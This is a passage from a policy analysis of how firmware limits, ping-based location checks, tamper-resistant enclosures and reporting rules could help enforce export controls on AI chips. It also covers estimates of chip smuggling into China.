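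A maker's firmware signing key is an even larger risk. Anyone who stole it, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could make altered firmware look genuine on every chip that trusts the key. Makers have reason to expect attempts, since in early 2022 a group of hackers threatened to publish a way around Nvidia's mining limiter if the company did not meet the group's demands.

A maker can enforce software limits more easily in the market for data-centre chips than it could in the gaming market. Large companies own most AI chips, and Biddle and colleagues observed that corporations mostly try to stay within the law and will police their own networks. These companies also want repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips. Petrie suggests making the firmware update a condition of keeping the warranty, or of easier approval for future purchases. Losing warranty cover would matter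 to a business that planned to run thousands of expensive processors for years, whereas DJI's refusal of cover could not have worried an army that expected to lose its drones anyway.

The risk of losing a warranty or access to future chips has the least effect on the buyers that export controls are mainly meant to stop. Someone who buys smuggled chips may have no warranty to lose and no lawful way to buy the next generation. A government buyer can also afford specialists and laboratory equipment. CNAS found that commercial chip security is not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

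The best remaining defence against an owner with physical access is to ensure that each chip has to be altered separately. Petrie considers cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips the most important ones to prevent. He expects physical attacks on a firmware-based limit to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* noted in 2025 that leading developers may train a system on more than 100,000 H100s. If altering a chip took one specialist a full working day, altering 100,000 would take 400 specialists a year.

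The drone figures give reason not to rely too much on that arithmetic. If the Russian group's claims are roughly right, its service centres altered about 500 drones a day. At that rate, 100,000 devices would take less than seven months. The centres were installing software that others had already written, which is much easier than modifying a processor. So having to handle each device will slow a determined state only if every chip also needs skilled physical work.

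To help limits hold when the owner has the device, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, each of which would check for permission separately, because a sophisticated physical attack on a firmware limit could target a single point of failure. This would not protect chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current security features withstand adversaries, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips. A government would therefore have to define such protection before requiring it.

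*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours firmware limits, presents them as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as perfect security or a replacement for export controls. The two consumer cases don't support a much stronger claim. A signed and regularly updated limit on data-centre chips would probably last longer than Nvidia's mining limiter, and it should be enough for companies that want to keep buying from the maker. It would delay a state that already holds the chips by an unknown amount of time.

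Testing could reduce the uncertainty about whether such limits hold before governments depend on them. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips, and Petrie wants researchers independent of the manufacturers to attack any licensing firmware before its release. Nvidia had declared its mining limiter impossible to remove, but two technology websites discovered that the company's own driver had removed it.

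## How can a chip's location be checked by timing its replies?

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, checks a chip's location from outside the device. A landmark server sends the chip a message and times the reply, and a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. By contrast, a drone with a built-in map works out its own position, so an owner who alters its software can change the result.

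Much of the later work on AI chips builds on Brass and Aarne's 2024 IAPS report. They adapted methods that other researchers designed mainly to check where cloud companies keep their customers' data. Those methods assume a company that quietly moves data abroad to save money, which is a much milder opponent than a smuggling network.

Enforcing export controls mostly requires checking that a chip is not in a restricted country. According to IAPS, this is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world, because knowing the chip's maximum distance from one well-placed server may be enough. Finding a chip requires an estimate of its position, and the IAPS report leaves several problems with this unsolved.

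### The exchange between server and chip

IAPS describes the cryptography only broadly. IAPS's later technical outline, which draws on interviews with seven professors, fills in more of the detail. In its simplest form the exchange has five steps:

1. The chip's maker gives each chip its own secret key, along with a certificate that lets a server recognise the chip's signature.
2. The landmark server generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
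3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The signature shows which chip replied, as long as nobody else has the key. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply, because the old signature would be for a different number. It also prevents the chip from answering early, because the chip can't sign a number it hasn't received. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021), a system for checking the locations of ordinary servers, includes a random number in each message to prevent early answers, though a server can still delay its answer.

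The landmark can do all the timing with its own clock. IAPS describes the chip sending the first message, stamped with the current time, but adds that either side could start and that the chip's clock is not essential. Not relying on the chip's clock is safer, because the owner has the chip and might tamper with it.

According to IAPS's outline, most AI chips need a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that works alongside them, to handle the connection to the landmark. The CPU should only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. If it could copy the chip's key or use it from a distance, the landmark would be measuring the distance to the CPU, and the chip could be somewhere else. The owner also has to let the messages through, because data-centre firewalls normally block this kind of traffic.

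The exchange doesn't give the server access to the data on the chip. Burga told AI Frontiers that it wouldn't reveal the chip's exact location or anything about what the customer was doing with it.

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore gives little information while chips are being shipped or stored. If a smuggler diverted a crate on its way to the data centre, no landmark would record a suspicious reply. The first sign would be that the chips never replied, and a regulator would notice this only if it had a record of which chips should have started replying by then.

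### From time to distance

The message has to reach the chip, and the reply has to come back. If the chip is at distance D and signals travel at speed v, the round trip takes at least 2D ÷ v. A server that measures a round-trip time t therefore knows that:

D ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in empty space, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 150 km of distance. In optical fibre, the limit is 100 km. IAPS gives the same fibre limit as 200 km per millisecond of one-way time.

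The limit holds even if the signal takes different routes out and back. Each route must be at least as long as the straight-line distance D between the server and the chip, so the round trip must be at least 2D.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number. If signing takes one millisecond, the limit on the chip's distance grows by 150 km, assuming signals travel at light speed, but it remains valid. The server could tighten the limit by subtracting the expected signing time, but the limit would be wrong if the chip signed faster than expected.

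This matters most for the hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose using instead of keys, because their program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. In that time, light could travel 435,000 km and back, which is farther than the Moon. The server would have to subtract the expected running time, which is almost the whole delay, and an error of 10 milliseconds would shift the estimated distance by 1,500 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could move the chip and hide the change within such variation, or run the program faster to offset the longer signal travel time.

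Congested cables, detours and slow equipment all lengthen the reply time and make the chip look farther away than it is, as does an owner who deliberately delays the reply. The chip can be farther away than the calculated maximum distance only if somebody has obtained its key, taken control of the landmark, or found a route that carries signals faster than the regulator assumed.

Sending messages over the ordinary internet can add a lot of delay. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to a website hosted in New York through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It traveled 11,050 km to reach a place about 7,500 km away. IAPS found a worse delay between Seoul and Shanghai, where the average round trip took about 356 milliseconds. That was slightly longer than the round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

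No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, and a signal in fibre can travel that far and back in about 200 milliseconds. A reply that takes 200 milliseconds or more could therefore have come from anywhere.

Because delays only add time, the fastest of several replies gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. IAPS's outline suggests that each landmark send a series of messages, typically 20, and keep the shortest time. Kohls and Diaz used 200.

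### A chip licensed for Johor

Suppose an American exporter has a licence to send a chip to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a random number and receives a correctly signed reply after 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in empty space, a signal can travel only 1,200 km in that time, so the chip must be within 600 km of Singapore.

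The southern Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds at light speed, or 20 through fibre. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or in mainland China, which is farther away. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the reply time.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at light speed | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
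|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 16 ms | 2,400 km | 1,600 km | Only if the signals travelled faster than they do in fibre |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km | Yes |
| 200 ms | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth | Yes |

The 4-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 600 km, an area that includes Johor but also Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and much of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. That is enough for a regulator who only wants to keep chips out of China, but one who has licensed the chip for Malaysia and not for Indonesia needs other evidence.

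A 25-millisecond reply does not rule China out, but it does not prove that the chip is there either. At fibre speed, the reply could have come from anywhere within 2,500 km, including Bangkok and Jakarta. It could also have come from Johor over a congested network. IAPS therefore suggests setting a fixed time limit and treating a restricted location as still possible if the reply takes longer. For this landmark, the limit would be about 13 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at light speed.

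Under this rule, the chip's owner has to prove that the chip is close enough. An honest owner in Johor has a wide margin, since a 4-millisecond reply uses less than a third of the time allowed. If the chip fails once, the regulator can test it again before accusing anyone. IAPS's outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging only chips that repeatedly give suspicious readings. The regulator can also compare a chip's replies with its earlier ones. If a chip answered in 4 milliseconds for six months and then began to take 25, someone might have moved it, although a change in the data centre's internet connection could have the same effect.

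The margin is much smaller near a restricted border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the same city in less than a millisecond, including the time to sign its reply. IAPS would therefore place landmarks more densely in Southeast Asia, East Asia and Eastern Europe than in South America or Africa, where a few servers could cover a whole continent.

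IAPS used real network timings between data centres to work through a similar case, with an imagined landmark in Osaka and a chip about 400 km away in Tokyo. The average one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip at most 933 km from the landmark. IAPS concluded that the chip was not in China. Part of North Korea was within that range, but IAPS considered such a quick reply from there extremely unlikely. In the same example, the buyer of a second chip had resold it to a company in Shanghai. Its one-way time was 24.24 milliseconds, which gave a limit of 4,848 km, so IAPS could not rule out China and recommended further investigation.

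The Tokyo result depends on the assumed speed. If signals could travel at the speed of light in empty space, the same reply time could come from a chip up to about 1,400 km away, a range that includes Shanghai and other parts of eastern China. A chip that really is in Tokyo would therefore fail this stricter test. A landmark in Tokyo would probably solve the problem, because a chip there would reply much faster and China would be just as far away.

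### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's measurement gives a circle on the map, with the landmark at the centre and the maximum distance as the radius. The chip must be inside every circle, so each new landmark can shrink the possible area. A distant landmark often adds nothing, because its circle is large enough to contain all the others.

A second landmark can also provide evidence that a chip has left Johor, which the one in Singapore cannot. Suppose the chip takes 25 milliseconds to answer Singapore but only 6 to answer a landmark in Hanoi. It must then be within 900 km of Hanoi, which is about 2,200 km from Johor. The regulator would know that someone had moved the chip, though not whether it was in China, Laos or Vietnam. An owner could hide the move by delaying the replies to both landmarks, but the chip would still fail to prove that it was in Johor.

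Circles based on the speed of light are large because real messages travel more slowly. Kohls and Diaz cite research that found effective internet speeds between 22% and 67% of the speed of light. Because the landmarks' locations are known, first measuring the delays between them makes it possible to draw smaller circles. IAPS's outline proposes fitting a curve to these measurements so that about 95% of landmark pairs are no farther apart than the curve predicts for their delay.

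The smaller circles are more useful for estimating a position, but they don't follow from physics alone. About one pair in twenty in the original measurements would break the rule, and the curve becomes outdated as networks change. A calibrated estimate is a good way to choose which chips to investigate, but a regulator accusing a company of smuggling would do better to rely on the physical limit.

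*VerLoc* shows how to turn many timings into one position, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites its approach as a way to locate AI chips. The program starts with a guessed position and calculates its distance from each reference server. It compares these distances with the ones estimated from the timings and moves the guess to reduce the overall mismatch, repeating until no small move improves the fit. To decide which country the target server is in, it lays a grid over the area where the circles around the reference servers overlap and scores each point by how well it fits the timings. It then picks the country with the highest total score.

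The location estimate is less reliable when the reference servers are all on one side of the target. Extra delay makes the target seem farther from those servers than it is, and there are no servers on the other side to correct the error. In Kohls and Diaz's simulations, 95% of the failed checks for Spain, in the corner of Europe, involved reference servers that lay mostly in one direction, compared with about 20% for Romania, which is more central.

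Countries next to China could have the same problem, because a regulator would probably want most of its landmark servers outside China. IAPS says servers inside China would make the estimates more precise, but Chinese agents could more easily reach those servers and make them report false times.

The number of landmarks needed depends on the task. IAPS estimated that several dozen at most would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could achieve good accuracy worldwide. The landmarks' connections also matter. In its outline, IAPS warns that some internet providers send domestic traffic through other countries, which might make a chip across town appear hundreds of kilometres away. It recommends connecting landmarks directly to the internet providers that serve the chips.

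### Why not use satellites or internet addresses?

Satellite signals are easy to fake and often cannot get into a data centre. A chip would also need an antenna, and AI chips have little room for one. Receivers that resist faked signals typically need even more hardware, such as several antennas. Governments reserve the existing encrypted signals for their armed forces.

Satellites could still help near borders, where timing is weakest. IAPS's outline suggests using Galileo, the European satellite system, whose signals are authenticated so that a receiver can check they are genuine. The owner would have to install an antenna and cooperate in other ways. This could suit a company that wants to prove its data centre is on the right side of a border.

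Locating a chip by its internet address needs no extra equipment, but the location listed for an address is only an entry in a database. Kohls and Diaz cite a study of Tor, a network for anonymous communication, which found that 194 of 6,042 servers (about 3%) were in a different country from the one listed for their address. Some of these errors may have been accidental.

### The H100 prototype

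Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary" version of the timing method has worked on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks. A regulator might therefore be able to start with existing data centres instead of building its own network.

The prototype is good evidence that chips already on the market can take part in the exchange. Neither account gives its accuracy, the number of chips or the distances involved, so we don't know how often chips in their declared locations would pass or whether the method would work close to a border. Nvidia has since developed its own software, which times messages to servers run by Nvidia. An Nvidia official said the software would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do, according to Deccan Chronicle's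 *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), but it does not cite a test for this figure. The best available numbers come from experiments that timed ordinary network connections.

### Kohls and Diaz's network measurements

Kohls and Diaz first tested *VerLoc* in a simulation of 1,000 servers at random places in fifteen European countries. Each server exchanged timed messages with at least 80 others. The median error was 103 km, and the program identified the right country 92% of the time. Mistakes were most common between small neighbouring countries.

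They then used real measurements from Nym, another network for anonymous communication, whose servers were already running a simplified version of the program. They selected 943 servers in Europe and estimated each one's location from its timings with 40 or 80 other servers. The median error fell to 60 km, and using 80 servers instead of 40 changed it by less than half a kilometre.

IAPS's outline describes this result as accuracy within a 100 km radius, which is too generous. The median error was 60 km, but the average was 178 km because some estimates were very wrong. *VerLoc*'s confidence test helped identify the bad estimates. The median error was 55 km for the roughly two-thirds of servers whose timings were consistent enough to pass, and 256 km for the rest.

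Some of these errors may have come from the recorded locations rather than the program. The servers' operators entered the locations themselves, usually giving the nearest town, and the researchers treated the centre of that town as the true position. If an operator gave the wrong town, a correct estimate would have been counted as an error.

The experiment showed that timing can usually place a server in the right part of Europe, where networks are dense and many other servers are nearby. Kohls and Diaz did not test AI chips or keys stored in hardware, and they studied dishonest servers only in simulation. They also tested only in Europe. Export controls depend heavily on places such as Malaysia and Thailand, where the same accuracy might require many more landmarks.

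### A V100 and a B200 in the cloud

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) came closer to the problem of locating AI chips. It describes a program meant to help customers who rent GPUs check what they are paying for. The program measures tiny differences in how quickly each part of a GPU reaches its memory and uses the pattern as a fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprint with network timings in a compact record that anyone can check.

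Their first location test gave a weak result. They measured the delay between a GPU rented in Sofia, Bulgaria, and 30 servers at known places. The smallest circle they could draw around a server from these delays had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out Singapore, New York and seven other distant cities, but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia. They had to use the machine's internet connection to settle the question.

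For the next tests they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world, and timed messages sent to the GPU's host computer instead of from it. With 167 landmarks, they placed an Nvidia V100, a model from 2017, within 270 km of its declared site. With 168, they placed a newer B200 within 44 km. In each test they also checked 11 false locations, and the timings ruled out all of them.

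The difference between the two chips came mainly from the nearest landmark. One device received a reply from the B200's host in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle of 79 km at fibre speed. The smallest circle for the V100 was 298 km. Since the B200's smallest circle is wider than 44 km, the 44 km figure may describe how close the best estimate came to the claimed site rather than the whole area where the chip could have been.

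A 169th landmark in the B200 test was almost certainly not at its registered location. It reported a reply in less than a millisecond, but that location was too far away for such a fast reply. Alpay and Alpay discarded the device because its result conflicted with all the others. A regulator with only two or three landmarks in a region would find such an error much harder to spot, so it would have to verify the landmarks' locations as carefully as the chips'.

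Rejecting all 11 decoys in the first test is weak evidence that the method can distinguish nearby places, because the decoys, which Alpay and Alpay describe as globally distributed, were mostly on other continents. An export-control agency more often needs to distinguish places a few hundred kilometres apart. An uncertainty of 270 km would be small enough to show that a chip in Johor was not in China, but too large to show the same for a chip in Hanoi.

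The timed replies also came from an open network port on the host computer, not from the GPU. The test therefore located the computer's internet connection, and the fingerprint separately identified the GPU the customer was using. Alpay and Alpay argue that the two together would expose a substitute machine that answered on the chip's behalf, but they did not try this with a dishonest host. They also did not move a GPU to see whether the timings would reveal the move. Their fingerprint test compared different models of GPU, and they relied on earlier research for the harder task of telling apart two chips of the same model. A smuggler leaving a decoy would probably use the same model.

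## How well does the timing check resist tampering?

A valid reply to a landmark server proves only that whoever answered had the chip's secret key. For the chip licensed for Johor, a 4-millisecond reply shows that the key is within 600 km of Singapore, but the chip is certain to be there only if the key has never left it. The timing check therefore depends on tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is for someone holding a device to change its behaviour or extract its secrets.

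IAPS acknowledges this assumption, which applies to any scheme in which a chip proves something about itself from a distance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which treats governments as the likely cheaters, describes protecting the key as the main security problem in checking locations remotely.

Nvidia's chips protect their keys through confidential computing, a set of features that encrypt a customer's data and let a chip prove what software it is running. Petrie and Aarne (2025) noted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia did not claim these features could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The features also worked on only one server at a time. Nvidia has since extended them, and its Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts traffic across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. But encrypting data moving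 between chips does not by itself stop someone from taking a chip apart to look for its key.

### Four weaknesses

The policy papers describe four main weaknesses in the timing check:

- Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it elsewhere.
- Whoever controls the network around a chip can change how long its messages take.
- An intruder on a landmark server can make it report false times.
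- A chip that never connects gives the landmarks nothing to measure.

These weaknesses call for different defences. Extracting a key takes specialists and laboratory equipment, whereas anyone can keep a chip offline.

### Recognising the chip by its physical traits

Tee and Happel avoid the risk of a stolen key by identifying a GPU from its hardware instead. Their program measures some of the small differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. It makes a GPU's processing units race repeatedly to update a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from one GPU to another, and the recorded results form a fingerprint.

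The program starts from a number called a seed and produces a different fingerprint for each seed. Like the random number in a signed exchange, the seed prevents an owner from reusing an old answer. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A trusted server would later send the chip one of those seeds, compare its answer with the record, and never use that seed again.

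Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and checked whether the other two matched the right GPU. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from a pair of runs raised accuracy to 100%. Since all 24 GPUs were the same model, the program was picking up differences between individual chips.

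The result is encouraging, but there could still be many errors when large numbers of chips are checked. The 95% confidence interval for the match rate in the paired runs extends down to 98.5%. If 1.5% of genuine chips failed to match, a regulator checking a million of them would get 15,000 false alarms in every round. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip as the number of chips grows, because more chips will resemble one another.

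The experiment's task was also easier than a regulator's would be. The program picked the closest match among 24 GPUs that were all on record. A smuggler's decoy might not be on record, so a regulator would have to decide how close a match must be before accepting it.

Tee and Happel have not established whether fingerprints stay the same after a chip has been shipped, restarted or run at a different temperature. They also don't know whether an adversary could work out the right answer without the chip. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some unseen, so that an adversary who had defeated the known ones could still fail the next check. The program can help identify a chip but does little to show where it is, because it is too slow for precise timing.

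Existing GPUs can run the program, but the regulator needs a trustworthy first record. For a chip already in use, someone would have to be sure they had the genuine chip when they took that record, perhaps during an inspection. Tee and Happel do not estimate when the method could be ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, reports that identifying chips by their physical traits still needs research on security and feasibility.

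### Sealing the chip

A sealed enclosure makes it harder to reach the key. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing the key.

Tamper-evident seals could be added to chips already in data centres. Petrie and Aarne point to nuclear monitoring, which uses seals and round-the-clock cameras, and note that data centres typically have cameras already. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists adapting seals and cameras to installed chips as a research project, so the method is not yet ready to use.

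A broken seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to do this without sending inspectors to the chips. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check for replicas and swapped labels, and could also examine any seals. An owner who had copied a chip's key could still answer a landmark but could not produce the chip for inspection.

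A small number of requests could expose a large diversion. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and has secretly moved 100 of them abroad. If BIS asks for 20 at random, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will be missing. If the company has moved only ten, the chance falls to about 18%.

Tamper-responsive enclosures need sensors, and usually a battery to keep them running when the power is off. One design runs a fine conducting mesh through the walls, so that breaking the mesh changes an electrical measurement and triggers the response. Another derives the key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. This second design needs no battery, but it may react too slowly to some attacks without additional sensors.

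The best evidence for these enclosures comes from specialised devices that protect cryptographic keys. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because the enclosure has to let out their heat, up to 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200, without giving an intruder a way in.

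An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip. But chips sometimes fail, and technicians would have to open the rack to replace them. Anyone who got into the rack would also have access to dozens of chips at once.

### Adding a guarded processor

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, combines a sealed enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, monitor the data going in and out, and sign statements about the chip. It is mainly meant to let rival governments verify how their AI models were trained without revealing trade secrets, but it could also answer location checks.

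A guarantee processor could be smaller and simpler than an AI chip, so outsiders could more easily examine it for flaws and backdoors. Together with the enclosure, it would protect the key and make it harder to alter the software that answers the landmarks. But it could not stop an owner from interfering with the network outside the enclosure.

Estimates of how long flexHEG would take depend on whether engineers add it to existing chips or build it into new ones. One way to add it is to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, assuming somebody took on the work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed location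 checks with strong tamper resistance as needing research and development.

Building flexHEG into new chips would be more secure, because an add-on is easier to separate from the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to include it in all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chipmakers began in January 2027, it would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

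Many of the parts already exist, and a prototype can measure a chip's power use, but this is still far from a complete device that has survived serious attempts to break it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but says early versions may have to compromise on security and might rely on locks, simple sensors and cameras.

### Placing landmarks closer to the chips

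Adding landmarks would make it harder to cheat by manipulating the network, and it wouldn't require touching the chips. The main benefit is that chips in permitted locations could pass the strict test based on the speed of light in empty space. If a landmark is 600 km from China, a chip must reply in less than 4 milliseconds to pass.

An honest chip 400 km from the same landmark would fail this test, because the signal's round trip would use up the full 4 milliseconds allowed even in perfectly straight fibre. A chip 50 km away would need only half a millisecond, leaving 3.5 milliseconds for detours, congestion and signing the message.

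IAPS expects landmarks near the chips to defeat most simple manipulation of network delays, but not careful manipulation tailored to those landmarks. It also suggests asking internet providers what route suspicious messages took. Without that information, the regulator may be unable to tell cheating from an ordinary network problem.

Additional landmarks can also help when an intruder controls one, because the others may contradict its false times. In its later technical outline, IAPS favours a method by Sheng and colleagues that stays accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised. They used 450 landmarks to locate machines in the United States to within roughly 100 km. However, each extra landmark is another server to protect, and the most useful sites are often close to the countries most likely to attack them. IAPS therefore recommends spreading landmarks across several companies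 and running their software in a protected part of each server.

The timing check is the quickest of the technical defences to deploy. A regulator could rent servers from cloud companies, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that adding location checks to existing chips could take as little as six months. Chips already sold would be covered if their owners installed the update.

### Treating silence as a warning

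Extra landmarks don't help with a chip that never connects. The main defence is to require owners to report. CNAS (2025) recommends location software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. Investigators could then identify missing chips and trace the companies that had handled them, but only with a complete chip registry.

IAPS would treat a chip as suspicious if it never reports or suddenly stops. Its outline would also require owners to tell the regulator when they sell or retire a chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal and that a missing signal prompt an investigation. The same rule would catch a chip whose enclosure had erased its key, since it could no longer sign a reply.

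A reporting rule could apply to chips already sold. A chip smuggled years earlier would probably never receive the new software, but it would still appear on the list of chips that had failed to report. The rule could take effect once lawful owners had time to install the update.

Many chips would fall silent for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. At that rate, faults would permanently silence about 4,500 of every million chips each year. Others would be in storage or cut off by a network failure. A smuggler could claim that a missing chip had broken, so the regulator would need proof, such as the failed chip itself.

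The argument for these rules is strong because they remove the benefit of not responding to a timing check, but it rests on reasoning rather than trials with AI chips. A missing response shows only that a chip is unaccounted for, and investigators would need other methods to find it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well those other methods work. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who might report them. The research group Epoch AI had used public records and satellite images to locate just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. A smuggler with a few hundred chips in an ordinary building would be much harder to find.

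### Who would the check stop?

An individual with one or two chips would probably struggle to extract a key or fake the chips' location to a network of nearby landmarks. Leaving the chips offline would be much easier, and this person might not care if they were listed as missing. This failure is tolerable for export controls because a few chips add very little to a country's ability to train advanced AI.

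Cheating would get harder as a smuggling company's operation grew. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concedes in its defence of the Chip Security Act that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips. If each false location had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure with 5,000 chips would be about 99%. This assumes that each chip is a separate risk, so exposure would be much less likely if one flaw worked on every chip.

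The threat of exposure has less effect on companies that don't intend to last. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips from a shell company or distributor in a third country, and that shell companies often disappear afterwards. Such a company doesn't need to defeat the timing check if it will be gone before anyone asks why the chips aren't responding. The check would put more pressure on distributors, server builders and data-centre operators that want to stay in business.

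For those companies, the software check is probably good enough to introduce now, along with a duty to report and occasional return requests. Waiting for sealed hardware would leave regulators without useful evidence for years. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the first draft of the Chip Security Act similarly required location checks first and then a study of further protections, such as anti-tamper features.

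Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per chip hard to estimate. A government that wants smuggled chips may not need to tamper with them, because it can keep them offline on its own territory, where American investigators cannot go. The timing check might still reveal which supplier lost them.

Tamper resistance matters more if a state has signed an agreement to limit AI development and wants to appear to comply. Inspectors could then make up for weaknesses in the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, with cameras and independent measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors would have ongoing access at first, and if doubts remained, the operator could cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says physical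 inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Between visits, timed replies would be a useful routine check on such a state, but other governments should not accept them as proof of where its chips are.

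## Would location checks catch smuggled chips, and at what cost?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" of computing power into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The central estimate for the number of physical chips is 466,000.

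Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). How many of those chips a location check would have caught depends largely on how they left the legal market.

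### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Epoch AI used reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China and reports of chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. Its middle assumption was that journalists and officials had detected about a quarter of all diversion, which gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

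The resale estimate is the number of sellers in China multiplied by the number of chips each sold in a year. The assumed range for 2024 was 38 to 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. Adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports gave about 700,000 chips. The sellers are fairly easy to find because reselling the chips is legal in China and they need customers. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The server listings that stated a quantity offered about 1,200 GPUs on average.

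The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much diversion has been detected. Known cases could be most of the total, if the share is 80%, or a small part of it, if the share is 10%. Epoch AI chose its middle value partly by looking at detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%), neither of which is much like moving servers across a border. The resale figures help narrow the range, but several cases appear in both sets of evidence.

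Other estimates are similar. CNAS calculated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Still, Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000.

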